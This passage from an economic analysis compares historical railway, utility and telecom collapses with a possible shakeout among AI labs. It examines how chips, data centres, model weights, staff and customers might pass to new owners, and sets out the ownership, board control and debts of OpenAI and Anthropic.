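Conrail thus ended up in the hands of surviving railway specialists, 29 years after Penn Central failed. Conrail's price had risen roughly fivefold in the ten years after the 1987 sale, so private shareholders made most of the gain from a recovery that taxpayers had financed. State ownership kept the network running until buyers wanted it and determined when the industry concentrated, but did not prevent concentration. Vanderbilt's proposal to turn stranded data centres into a public cloud would face similar pressure to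 sell once the assets became profitable.

### Insull's power companies

Samuel Insull, once Thomas Edison's secretary, built Commonwealth Edison into Chicago's electricity supplier. He then used holding companies, whose main assets are shares in other companies, to control power companies in more than thirty states. When his holding companies collapsed, investors lost more than $2 billion, according to Kshirsagar, but most of the power stations kept running.

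In an invented example, a power company has $100 million of plant, paid for with $75 million of bonds and non-voting shares and $25 million of voting shares. A holding company buys just over half of the voting shares for $13 million. It raises three-quarters of that money from its own bonds and non-voting shares, and the remaining $3.25 million from its own voting shares. Anyone who owns $1.7 million of those, just over half, controls the holding company and, through it, the power company.

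If the plant loses a tenth of its value, the power company's voting shares fall from $25 million to $15 million, and the company is still solvent. But the holding company's stake falls to $7.8 million, which is less than the $9.75 million of bonds and non-voting shares that rank ahead of its own voting shares, so those voting shares are worthless. With several more layers above, a small fall in the plant's value would be enough to ruin the company at the top.

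In 1930 Insull spent $56 million to buy out Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier who had been collecting shares in Insull's companies. He borrowed much of the money from banks, with shares as collateral. As the stock market fell, the banks asked for more shares until he had none left to pledge. Middle West Utilities, his largest holding company, could not renew a $10 million loan and went into receivership in April 1932. Insull resigned from his companies that summer and fled to Europe. Juries in Chicago later acquitted him.

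Creditors gained influence first. They reorganised Middle West in 1935 as the Middle West Corporation, with much less debt. Commonwealth Edison, which had never gone bankrupt, continued under a chairman acceptable to the banks. If nothing further had happened, financiers would have ended up in control, much as they did at the Southern Railway.

In 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal stock market regulator, to generally limit each holding company to a single connected system of power lines. Groups with utilities scattered across the country had to sell or hand over most of them. The industry fought the law in court until the Supreme Court upheld its break-up rules in 1946. Between 1938 and 1958 the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 to 18.

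The Middle West Corporation gave up its utilities piece by piece and dissolved around 1950. Several of its southwestern companies became Central and South West, which American Electric Power bought in 2000. Commonwealth Edison merged with a Philadelphia utility the same year to form Exelon. Control therefore usually passed to regulated regional specialists with many small shareholders, a process that took about eighteen years.

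The law also kept out the kind of buyer that Shleifer and Vishny describe. Few companies from other industries wanted to buy a large utility, because the Act's restrictions would then apply to their other businesses. Congress repealed the Act in 2005, after seventy years. Within months Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, completed a $5.1 billion purchase of PacifiCorp, a utility serving several western states.

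None of the three views about AI gives much weight to this outcome. A government that disliked the owners left after a bust could order them to sell, without taking over anything itself. Wheeler wants American authorities to act before a bust, but the 1935 Act came three years after one. The Act worked partly because each power company could operate on its own. A frontier lab that had to separate its models from its computing power or its customers might not be able to train the next model.

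### Telecom networks after 2000

Telephone and internet companies spent the late 1990s laying far more optical fibre than anyone needed. Prices for carrying data collapsed, and many companies that had borrowed to build networks went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. According to Kshirsagar, Level 3 then bought the assets of several failed competitors, Verizon absorbed WorldCom, and other companies reassembled AT&T.

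Global Crossing owned undersea cables and land networks that connected the Americas, Europe and Asia. Investors valued it at around $50 billion at its peak. It filed for Chapter 11 in January 2002 with $22.4 billion of assets on its books and $12.4 billion of debt. Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong conglomerate, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia agreed to buy 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million, which valued all of its new shares at about $407 million. Hutchison withdrew in April 2003 after American security officials objected to it. Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought the full 61.5% stake, and the purchase closed in December 2003.

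ST Telemedia was a cash-rich outsider to the American market, owned by Temasek, the Singapore government's investment company. But it invested in telecoms elsewhere, so it knew the industry better than the outsider in the invented example. The low price does not prove that there was a fire sale in Shleifer and Vishny's sense, because with so much unused fibre in the ground, the network may not have been worth much to anyone in 2003.

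Level 3 bought Global Crossing in October 2011, paying with shares worth about $1.9 billion when the deal was announced and taking on its debts. ST Telemedia became Level 3's largest shareholder. CenturyLink, an American telephone company, bought Level 3 in November 2017 for about $34 billion including debt, and later renamed itself Lumen. Lumen has since sold the Latin American business to Stonepeak, an investment firm, and the European business to Colt, a network operator, so parts of Global Crossing were still changing hands more than twenty years after it failed.

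**Level 3** had also borrowed heavily to build a network and could easily have gone bankrupt too. In July 2002 three investors, including Berkshire Hathaway, lent it $500 million, which they could convert into shares. Level 3 used its stronger position to buy other companies. Early in 2003 it bought most of Genuity for less than $250 million. Genuity had raised $1.9 billion in a stock market listing less than three years earlier.

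Level 3 also bought the network of Williams Communications, which failed in April 2002. Leucadia National, an investment company that specialised in troubled businesses, paid $330 million for 44% of Williams and later bought the rest. It sold the network to Level 3 in December 2005. This two-step sale followed the pattern in the invented example and was complete about three and a half years after Williams failed.

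Level 3's history is relevant to whether a specialist lab could come out ahead. Some outsiders with money at the bottom of the bust financed Level 3, which knew how to run networks, instead of buying networks themselves. Anthropic's listing has given it a far larger reserve than Level 3 had. But Level 3 lost money in most of the years after the outsiders invested, and a bigger telephone company eventually bought it, so a specialist can win a shakeout without staying independent.

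WorldCom, which had bought the long-distance telephone company MCI for roughly $40 billion in 1998, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 after admitting accounting fraud. It was the largest bankruptcy to that date. Creditors exchanged most of their $41 billion of claims for shares and new debt, and the company emerged in April 2004 under the MCI name. This put financiers in control of the network, and they sold it within two years.

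Two telephone companies bid for MCI. Qwest offered about $9.9 billion, but MCI's board accepted about $8.5 billion from Verizon in May 2005. Qwest had heavy debts and would have paid partly with its shares, and many of MCI's large business customers said they preferred Verizon. The purchase closed in January 2006. A seller will sometimes turn down the highest bid if customers might leave, and an AI lab's business customers could influence who buys it in the same way.

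**AT&T** never went bankrupt. In 1984 a settlement with the government split the old telephone monopoly. AT&T kept long-distance calls, and seven regional companies got the local lines. AT&T and MCI had to pay the regional companies to connect their calls. A 1996 law let the regional companies gradually enter the long-distance business, and let AT&T and MCI compete with them locally by renting their lines at regulated rates.

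In March 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the rules that made renting those lines cheap. In July AT&T said it would stop seeking new household customers. SBC, one of the regional companies, agreed in January 2005 to buy AT&T for about $16 billion. The purchase closed in November, and SBC took the AT&T name. The new owner was a specialist, and settling control took less than a year.

Of these histories, those of AT&T and MCI fit the hyperscaler view best. Verizon and SBC earned steady income from mobile phones and from local lines, which their long-distance rivals had to rent. They entered the long-distance business themselves and bought AT&T and MCI once the two had weakened. Similarly, AI labs rent computing power from hyperscalers that sell competing models. The long-distance companies lost their household business partly because the court ruling ended their legal right to cheap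 access to local lines. Labs have no such right and depend on contracts and on having several suppliers.

### The cases compared

The last column of the table shows the years until the company reached an owner or group of owners that kept control for at least five years without being ordered to give it up. This rule is a judgement, and a different one would change some of the numbers.

| Company in trouble | First new controller | Kind of heir | Later owner | Years to settle |
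|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richmond Terminal, 1892 | Morgan's trustees, 1894 | Financier | Southern Railway's shareholders, 1914 | 2, or 22 until the shareholders had their votes back |
| Union Pacific, 1893 | Harriman and Kuhn, Loeb, 1897 | Specialist with a financier's money | The same group | 4 |
| Northern Pacific, 1893 | Morgan and Hill, 1896 | Financier and specialist | Hill's group | 11 |
| Middle West Utilities, 1932 | Creditors, 1935 | Financiers, until Congress ordered a break-up | Regional utilities | About 18 |
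| Penn Central, 1970 | Conrail, 1976 | State | Norfolk Southern and CSX, 1999 | 6, or 29 until the final split |
| Global Crossing, 2002 | ST Telemedia, 2003 | Cash-rich outsider linked to a state | Level 3, 2011; CenturyLink, 2017 | 2, or 15 until CenturyLink |
| Williams Communications, 2002 | Leucadia, 2002 | Cash-rich outsider | Level 3, 2005 | 3 to 4 |
| WorldCom, 2002 | Creditors, 2004 | Financiers | Verizon, 2006 | 3 to 4 |
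| AT&T, no bankruptcy | SBC, 2005 | Specialist | The same company | Under 1 |

In seven of the nine cases, bankers, creditors, outside investors or a government were the first to take at least partial control. Established operators later took over four of those seven companies. Shleifer and Vishny's theory describes the first step fairly well, and Klepper's emphasis on experience fits the second. If AI followed this pattern, lenders or rich outsiders might hold much of a failed lab's property for a few years before a hyperscaler or a surviving lab took it over. The owners two years into the shakeout could therefore easily be different from the eventual ones.

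Nine cases are too few to give a meaningful percentage, and they are not a random sample. They are famous partly because the companies were so large. Hundreds of small railways and local telephone companies also failed, and many may have been taken over directly by a neighbouring company without anyone writing a history of it. All nine cases are also American, and the new owners might have been different in a country with a different bankruptcy law or more state ownership.

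The categories are also looser than they look in the table. Harriman ran railways with bankers' money, so he could be classed as a financier instead. ST Telemedia was an investor, a telecom company and an arm of a government, so it could be classed as a specialist. Either change would alter the tally.

The government decided several of the outcomes. American officials kept Hutchison from buying into Global Crossing, Congress broke up the utilities and created Conrail, and courts dissolved the Northern Pacific's holding company and ended AT&T's access to cheap lines. A theory based on which firms had cash and skill would not have predicted any of these decisions, though each followed from the network's importance to the public.

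The new owners also had an easier task than the owner of a frontier lab would. The track from Omaha to Utah and the cables under the Atlantic were already built, and an ordinarily competent owner could keep them working for decades. A frontier lab has to train another model within months to keep its position, so an owner who only maintained what the lab already had would soon fall behind.

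## Whether AI's chips, models and staff can be inherited

A buyer of a failed AI lab would get models that would soon be out of date, chips that lose value every year, and grid connections that mostly hold their value. The staff could resign the day after the sale. The likely successor depends partly on which of these assets last, and on whether the others are useful without the people who built them.

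### How long AI chips stay useful

Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. Kshirsagar imagines a bust in 2027 that strands a data centre full of two-year-old Nvidia H100s (a chip that went on sale in 2022) and calls them "comparatively worthless". Companies assume longer lives in their accounts. Feeley notes that CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years, and that Nebius moved from four years to five in January 2026. A longer assumed life lowers the cost recorded each year, which gives companies a reason to choose one. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, recalls that the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies in 2025 of inflating their profits this way.

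Rental prices are a better guide, because they show what customers will pay for an older chip. The 57% fall in H100 rents by October 2025 fitted Kshirsagar's estimate fairly well, but then rents rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase by the spring of 2026, as demand for Anthropic's coding tools and for open-weight models outran supply. In early September an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, 22% more than a month earlier. Businesses that could not get enough newer chips were renting old ones instead, according to 정. The exact rent is uncertain, since in mid-October customers were paying $2.74 while providers advertised $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

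The H100, a four-year-old design, became more expensive to rent during 2026, which weakens the argument that obsolescence alone makes chips worthless. Feeley wrote in October that a sustained recovery in H100 rents would change his gloomy view of neocloud loans, but that he saw none. By then, rents had been well above their 2025 low for at least half a year.

Scarcity caused much of the recovery, though, and it eased in November. Parekh lists several signs. SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, the H100's successor, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5, roughly 23% below the market rate. Rents for the B300, a top Blackwell chip, fell 24% from their mid-October peak. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026)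 cites a report by The Information that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's best chips dropped 30% to 40% within weeks. The article attributes the drop to costlier credit, delays in building data centres, and new export rules that left a temporary surplus of chips in the United States.

The evidence for a collapse in rents is mixed. The B200, another Blackwell chip, rented for $9.52 in late November, up from $6.75 in early September, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Featherless AI, a smaller company, signed a lease of three to five years at 20% below October's average, a smaller discount than The Information reported. Musk said rents for the large clusters that labs use for training were still rising, though he has some of those clusters to rent out. So far this looks like the end of a price spike, but more supply is coming.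 JPMorgan expects manufacturers to ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026.

Electricity also affects how long owners keep old chips. A B200 server draws about 40% more power than an H100 server, but in September each B200 chip rented for about twice as much as an H100. An owner with a fixed power supply would do better to replace its H100s as soon as it could afford to. In a bust few owners could, so old chips would probably run longer at low rents. They would still be good enough to serve finished models and train small ones, which would help companies that use open-weight models. Anthropic's decision about the H200s suggests that a frontier lab would want newer chips.

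### A loan secured on chips

Lenders usually advance 70% to 80% of a cluster's value, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026). In a hypothetical example, a neocloud buys a $1 billion cluster with an $800 million loan repaid evenly over five years. The table compares, in millions of dollars, the debt with the chips' resale value at three rates of decline.

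| End of year | Still owed | Value, falling 40% a year | Value, falling 30% a year | Value, falling 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
| 2 | 480 | 360 | 490 | 640 |
| 3 | 320 | 216 | 343 | 512 |
| 4 | 160 | 130 | 240 | 410 |

If the chips lose 40% of their value a year, they don't cover the debt at any of these dates. A lender that seized them after two years would recover at most $360 million of the $480 million it was owed. At 30% a year the chips cover the debt, but by only $10 million at the end of the second year. The loan stays covered only if the chips lose less than about 31% a year. H100 rents fell by roughly 34% a year in the two years to October 2025, slightly faster than that, and then recovered.

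A sudden drop in chip prices can also erase a comfortable margin between the chips' value and the debt. Suppose the chips lose 20% of their value a year for two years and are worth $640 million, with $480 million still owed. If a bust then cut their value by another 30%, they would be worth $448 million, less than the debt. Multi-year rents on some chips fell by 30% in November, although resale prices may not follow rents exactly.

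None of this matters to the lender while the neocloud keeps paying, so banks look first at how much cash the project will generate. Nishball and colleagues say that banks want a project to generate at least 1.3 times the interest and repayments due in each period. If the invented loan carried 6% interest, the neocloud would owe $48 million of interest and $160 million of repayment in the first year, so it would need to generate about $270 million after running costs.

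A five-year contract with a hyperscaler could guarantee that income, but some contracts are shorter than the loans they support. In August 2026, CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years, backed by customer contracts averaging about three years, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). With the same mismatch, the hypothetical neocloud would still owe $320 million when its contracts ended and would have to rent out its three-year-old chips at the market price.

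A neocloud whose chips are worth more than its debt can sell them or borrow elsewhere, so its lenders do not need to seize them. If the chips are worth less than the debt, the lenders are likely to end up with them and lose money. Neoclouds are therefore more likely to survive if their chips become obsolete slowly.

### The credit squeeze on neoclouds

Neoclouds were finding it easier to borrow until the summer of 2026. In June, Applied Digital, which builds data centres, sold $1.59 billion of bonds for a CoreWeave site at 7%, down from 10% the previous November, according to Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*. CoreWeave sold bonds yielding 9.675% the same month.

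*CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the price of those CoreWeave bonds had fallen so far by mid-October that they yielded about 15%. *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (Slashdot, 2026) quoted a Reuters report that described the price as distressed. CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, and refinancing all of it at 15% instead of 9.675% would cost almost $1.9 billion more a year. The company would not have to refinance everything at once, though, and it can borrow at much lower rates against a strong customer's contract. It paid 5.9% on part of a loan backed by a contract with Meta.

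Nebius borrowed from Citi for 364 days while the market for riskier bonds was shut, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). A loan that short must be replaced within the year, so it postpones the need for longer-term funding. The analysts quoted in Burns's *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (2026) thought heavily indebted neoclouds still had other ways to raise money.

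B300 rents peaked in the same weeks that CoreWeave's bonds fell, so falling rents probably did not start the squeeze. Lenders seem to have worried more about the neoclouds' debts and customers. The squeeze then helped push rents down, because companies rent and buy fewer chips when they cannot borrow. This resembles the fire sales Shleifer and Vishny described. Companies with cash or good credit would benefit, and in late 2026 these included Anthropic as well as the hyperscalers and SpaceX.

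### Taking over a working cluster

A lender may recover more by keeping a cluster running than by selling its chips. In June 2025 Musk's xAI borrowed $5 billion through Morgan Stanley. If xAI defaulted, the lenders could take over Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips in Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they recovered the loan, according to *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026). Some of the debt carried interest of as much as 12.5%, which suggests that lenders thought it was risky.

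The lenders may no longer have that right. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported in March that xAI and X were about to repay their debts in full, and those debts probably included this loan. McNulty describes a different arrangement for Colossus 2, xAI's next cluster. A separate company buys the chips with about $7.5 billion of shareholders' money and $12.5 billion of debt, and leases them to xAI for five years. Its lenders have a claim on the chips but not on xAI's wider business, so a default would not give them Grok.

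A lender that took over the whole cluster would still need people who knew how to run it. McNulty cites Meta's published figures from training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which show 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, 220 of them from faulty chips or their memory. At that rate about 9% of chips would fail each year, or around 50 a day at Colossus. Some faulty chips produce wrong answers without stopping, so a training run can finish normally and leave a damaged model. The engineers know which racks overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable, and McNulty says most of this is never written down.

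A buyer of a chip cluster has far less information than a buyer of the aircraft that Franks, Seth and colleagues studied. A plane comes with standard maintenance records, and certified appraisers can value it. A lender that took over a cluster would probably have to keep the old operating team or hire a rival cloud company to run it. The hyperscalers and the stronger neoclouds are best placed to run it for the lender.

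SpaceX has since shown that a cluster can be worth a lot to a company that did not build it. Its engineers had trouble linking the first Colossus to their other data centres because of delays in the connections and mismatched chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX then rented out the facility for $1.25 billion a month. Four months of that rent would have covered the June 2025 loan, before running costs. However, the lease began during a shortage, and Parekh says either side can end SpaceX's rental contracts with 90 days' notice. SpaceX also kept ownership of the cluster, which is easier than handing it over to lenders after a default.

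### Powered sites

The building, the electrical equipment and the grid connection are the parts of an AI company that most resemble railway track. Feeley calls the chip "the consumable" and the megawatt "the collateral". By his figures, 2,061 gigawatts of American power generation and storage was waiting for grid connections at the end of 2025. That figure and the 61-month median connection time cover projects that supply electricity, so they show that new power is slow to arrive but don't measure how long a data centre has to wait for a connection.

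Older data centers also need some work to house newer chips. Blackwell chips are often packed into racks that need liquid cooling and use around three times as much power as a typical H100 rack. A site built in 2023 may have a suitable grid connection but lack the cooling for these racks. Refitting it costs money, but a buyer could still have it running years before a new site.

Often the failed company does not own the site. CoreWeave rents some of its buildings from developers such as Applied Digital, so if CoreWeave failed, the landlord and its bondholders would keep the site and look for another tenant. A hyperscaler could sign a lease without buying anything from CoreWeave. Hyperscalers can use such sites sooner than most, because they already have new chips on order and customers waiting. SpaceX could too, and so could Anthropic if developers trusted it to pay the rent for 15 or 20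 years.

### Weights, code and data

Model weights are the easiest asset to transfer, because they can be copied in hours. When a lab licenses its weights to a cloud company, both can serve the model. Someone who buys the weights at a bankruptcy auction might therefore find that a competitor is already selling the same model.

Weights also lose value quickly, because competitors release better models every few months. Parekh notes that the price of Anthropic's tokens fell 49% between late August and late November 2026. A buyer that could not train a successor would face a similar fall in prices with nothing new to sell. Its model would still be useful for routine work, but good open-weight models are too, and anyone can download those.

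To train a successor to the lab's model, the buyer would need the lab's code, data and experimental records. Much of the code is tuned for particular chips, so if the lab trained on Google's TPUs, a buyer with only Nvidia chips would have to rewrite parts of it. The training data also has legal limits on its use. A publisher may have licensed its archive to the lab alone, and customers may have shared their data on terms that a new owner cannot change. The experimental records cover thousands of failed attempts, and only the lab's researchers can easily tell which are worth repeating.

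### Staff, and deals that hire without buying

Creditors can seize an AI company's chips, but they cannot take over its staff. California, where most American frontier labs have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Large technology companies have therefore got much of what they wanted from smaller AI companies by hiring their leaders and licensing their technology instead of buying the companies. The prices in the table are press estimates.

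| Company and date | Buyer and price | Who moved | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, March 2024 | Microsoft, about $650 million | Two of three founders and most of about 70 staff | A smaller company selling AI to businesses |
| Adept, June 2024 | Amazon, about $330 million | The chief executive and around two thirds of staff | A small team building AI agents |
| Character.AI, August 2024 | Google, about $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | The chatbot app, its users and about 100 staff |
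| Windsurf, July 2025 | Google, about $2.4 billion | The chief executive and about 40 staff | The product, brand, customers and most staff |
| Groq, December 2025 | Nvidia, about $20 billion | The founder and most staff | A cloud service |
| Hume AI, January 2026 | Google, price undisclosed | The chief executive and about seven engineers | A company selling voice technology |

Groq, which is unrelated to Musk's Grok, designs chips, and Windsurf made a coding tool. The other four trained their own models. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have required a lot of attention to raising money for its models. It had earlier considered raising more money or selling the whole company to rescue itself, but needed to do neither once Amazon paid for a licence and hired the team.

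Buyers valued the people more than the models. The licences were mostly non-exclusive, so the smaller companies could keep using their technology, but some had little use for it without the people who created it. Adept stopped training general models and focused on agents. Character.AI relied more on models built by others. Both companies would have kept most of their value if the weights had been the main asset.

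Windsurf is the clearest example of one company being split between several firms. OpenAI had agreed to buy the whole company for about $3 billion, but the deal lapsed. Google then hired the chief executive and the core researchers. Within days Cognition, a start-up that makes an AI coding agent, bought the rest, including the brand, more than 350 business customers and about $82 million in annual revenue. Three weeks later Cognition cut 30 jobs and offered buyouts to the remaining staff of roughly 200.

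Every buyer in the table was a hyperscaler or Nvidia, which favours the hyperscaler view. These companies could pay in cash and offer staff shares in a profitable company. But the staff can leave again. Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back the two founders of Character.AI, and one of them, Noam Shazeer, left for OpenAI within two years. John Jumper also left Google, for Anthropic. These cases are few and famous, but they suggest that a rich employer cannot count on keeping researchers it has effectively bought.

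The approach might not work as well for a lab the size of OpenAI or Anthropic. Google needed only about 30 people from Character.AI, while Anthropic has 5,300 employees. A buyer would have to move whole teams and perhaps give them access to the same code, which would look like a takeover to competition authorities. The British authority ruled in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger, though it cleared the deal. But a few hundred researchers might do most of the design work on a new model, and in a crisis several rivals could each hire some of them.

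### Customers

A buyer cannot count on inheriting a firm's customers, because they can leave before the sale closes. Kulp (2026), in *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, quotes analyst Holger Mueller as saying that a company using a neocloud only for training can simply "move to the next neocloud or a traditional cloud". He thinks moving a live system with its data is harder. Greg Clark, an executive at the IT company GDT, warned that replacement computing power was very difficult to find.

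A lab that wanted a failed rival's customers would therefore need spare chips to serve them. In a bust caused by tight credit, Anthropic could probably rent those chips cheaply, as SpaceX's offer of the H200s suggests. If the bust came from customers cutting their spending, there would be plenty of chips but fewer customers to win.

### Which assets resemble track and fibre

The estimates of useful life in this table are rough judgements from the evidence above.

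| Asset | Useful life | Like track or fibre? | Heir it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered sites | Decades, with refits | Yes | Hyperscalers and SpaceX, after landlords or lenders |
| Chips | Two to three years for frontier training, five or more for running models | Partly | Lenders briefly, then cloud companies that can run them |
| Model weights | Months at the frontier | No, and several companies can hold copies | Licence holders, including hyperscalers |
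| Code and data | Short without the original team | No | Whoever hires the team |
| Staff | Until they resign | No | Hyperscalers and Nvidia in past deals; Anthropic and OpenAI also attract researchers |
| Customers | Until a better or cheaper product appears | No | Labs with strong models and spare computing power |

The hyperscalers have the strongest claim on the assets that last. Anthropic can compete for researchers and customers, the assets that matter most to a frontier lab, as long as its money and reputation hold up. OpenAI could do the same unless it were the lab that failed.

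SpaceX is the best evidence that owning chips and data centres is not enough to keep a company focused on developing frontier AI. It owns some of the largest clusters and trains its own models, yet it earns much of its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine and has warned that renting out chips might pay better than developing new AI. A company that inherited a failed lab's data centres but not its researchers could easily choose to rent them out too.

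## Who holds claims on the labs, and what happens when one runs out of money

Hyperscalers hold some of the largest claims on OpenAI and Anthropic, which would affect who got the researchers, customers and data centres if either lab failed. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, sells it computing power, licenses its models and is owed money on its unpaid bills. Amazon and Google have a similar mixture of claims on Anthropic. A foundation appoints OpenAI's board, a trust and the founders appoint Anthropic's, and none of the three hyperscalers appoints either board. Once a lab can't pay its debts, its creditors gain more power than those who appoint its board.

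### Who owns the labs

Published figures for OpenAI's ownership are often out of date. 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026) gives Microsoft 27%, but that figure dates from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation. The funding round completed in March 2026 added new shares equal to about a seventh of the company. Amazon invested $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank invested $30 billion each, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). If Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation bought few of the new shares, their stakes fell to roughly 23% and 22%.

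The SoftBank figure in the table comes from 新浪网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), and Amazon's stake in OpenAI comes from Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Nvidia's stake is an estimate based on the price it paid. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic come from Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026).

| Lab | Holder | Approximate stake | Power over the board |
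|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 23% | Appoints no directors |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 22%, plus rights to more shares | Appoints and removes all directors |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | 13% | Appoints no directors |
| OpenAI | Amazon | 5% | Appoints no directors |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | 3–4% | Appoints no directors |
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6%, plus notes that could convert into shares | None, because its shares carry no vote |
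| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% | None, because its shares carry no vote |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | About a tenth | One special share with 50.1% of most votes |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing | Elects a majority of directors |

The Foundation, the non-profit that OpenAI began as, chooses the company's board even though Microsoft owns a slightly larger share, as *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) explains. The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions when they let the 2025 reorganisation go ahead. On safety and security questions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, and a Foundation committee can stop the release of a model.

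The Foundation also held OpenAI shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year. If OpenAI failed, the Foundation would lose most of its wealth, so it would be tempted, like any other shareholder, to accept a rescue on poor terms.

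Anthropic has separated votes from ownership more thoroughly. Its co-founders jointly own a company that holds their special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote however many shares Anthropic issues. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days.

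The trust's power does not expire. Anthropic says the trustees own none of its shares and are independent of management and investors. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

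loops (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance if it was going to transfer a sufficiently capable model or if a majority of its shares was changing hands. The trust could try to stop the deal, but only through the directors it had appointed.

### Licences and debts

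Microsoft has the widest technology rights of any outside company. Under the October 2025 agreement, it could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reports that Microsoft gave up exclusive access when the two companies later revised their partnership. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft also gained the freedom to compete directly with OpenAI. If the revision did not change the 2032 date, Microsoft could keep offering OpenAI's models for years after a change of owner.

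Amazon and Google appear to have narrower rights. They sell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Selling a model does not normally entitle a cloud company to use the weights to train its own successor to that model. But Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts before publishing them, so outsiders cannot rule out wider rights.

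The hyperscalers and a chip supplier are also major creditors, or would become so in a crisis. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future computing and infrastructure leases at $417 billion. Broadcom, which designs chips with Google, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of rent for equipment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic adds the 9% interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. At that rate, $10 billion of notes would grow to about $15.6 billion in five years.

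Amazon has kept part of its investment in Anthropic as convertible notes, which could lift its stake to 23.6%. It cannot convert them while it owns more than 12% of Anthropic, and it chose not to waive that limit for the listing. The choice may protect Amazon in a bust, because noteholders normally get paid before shareholders.

Microsoft has more to lose at OpenAI. Prior (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal that OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the following quarter, about 11% of the total. Microsoft would therefore have good reason to lend OpenAI money to keep it going.

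### Three ways out for a lab short of cash

| Route | Who decides | What happens to the Foundation or trust | Does the old charter apply to the new owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down round | The board and the new investors | Keeps its powers unless investors make it give them up | Yes, until shareholders amend it |
| Distressed merger | The board and the shareholders with control | Usually loses its powers when the deal closes | Only if the buyer agrees to keep it |
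| Chapter 11 | Creditors and a judge | Keeps its powers at first, then probably loses them | No, if the buyer takes only the assets |

### A down round

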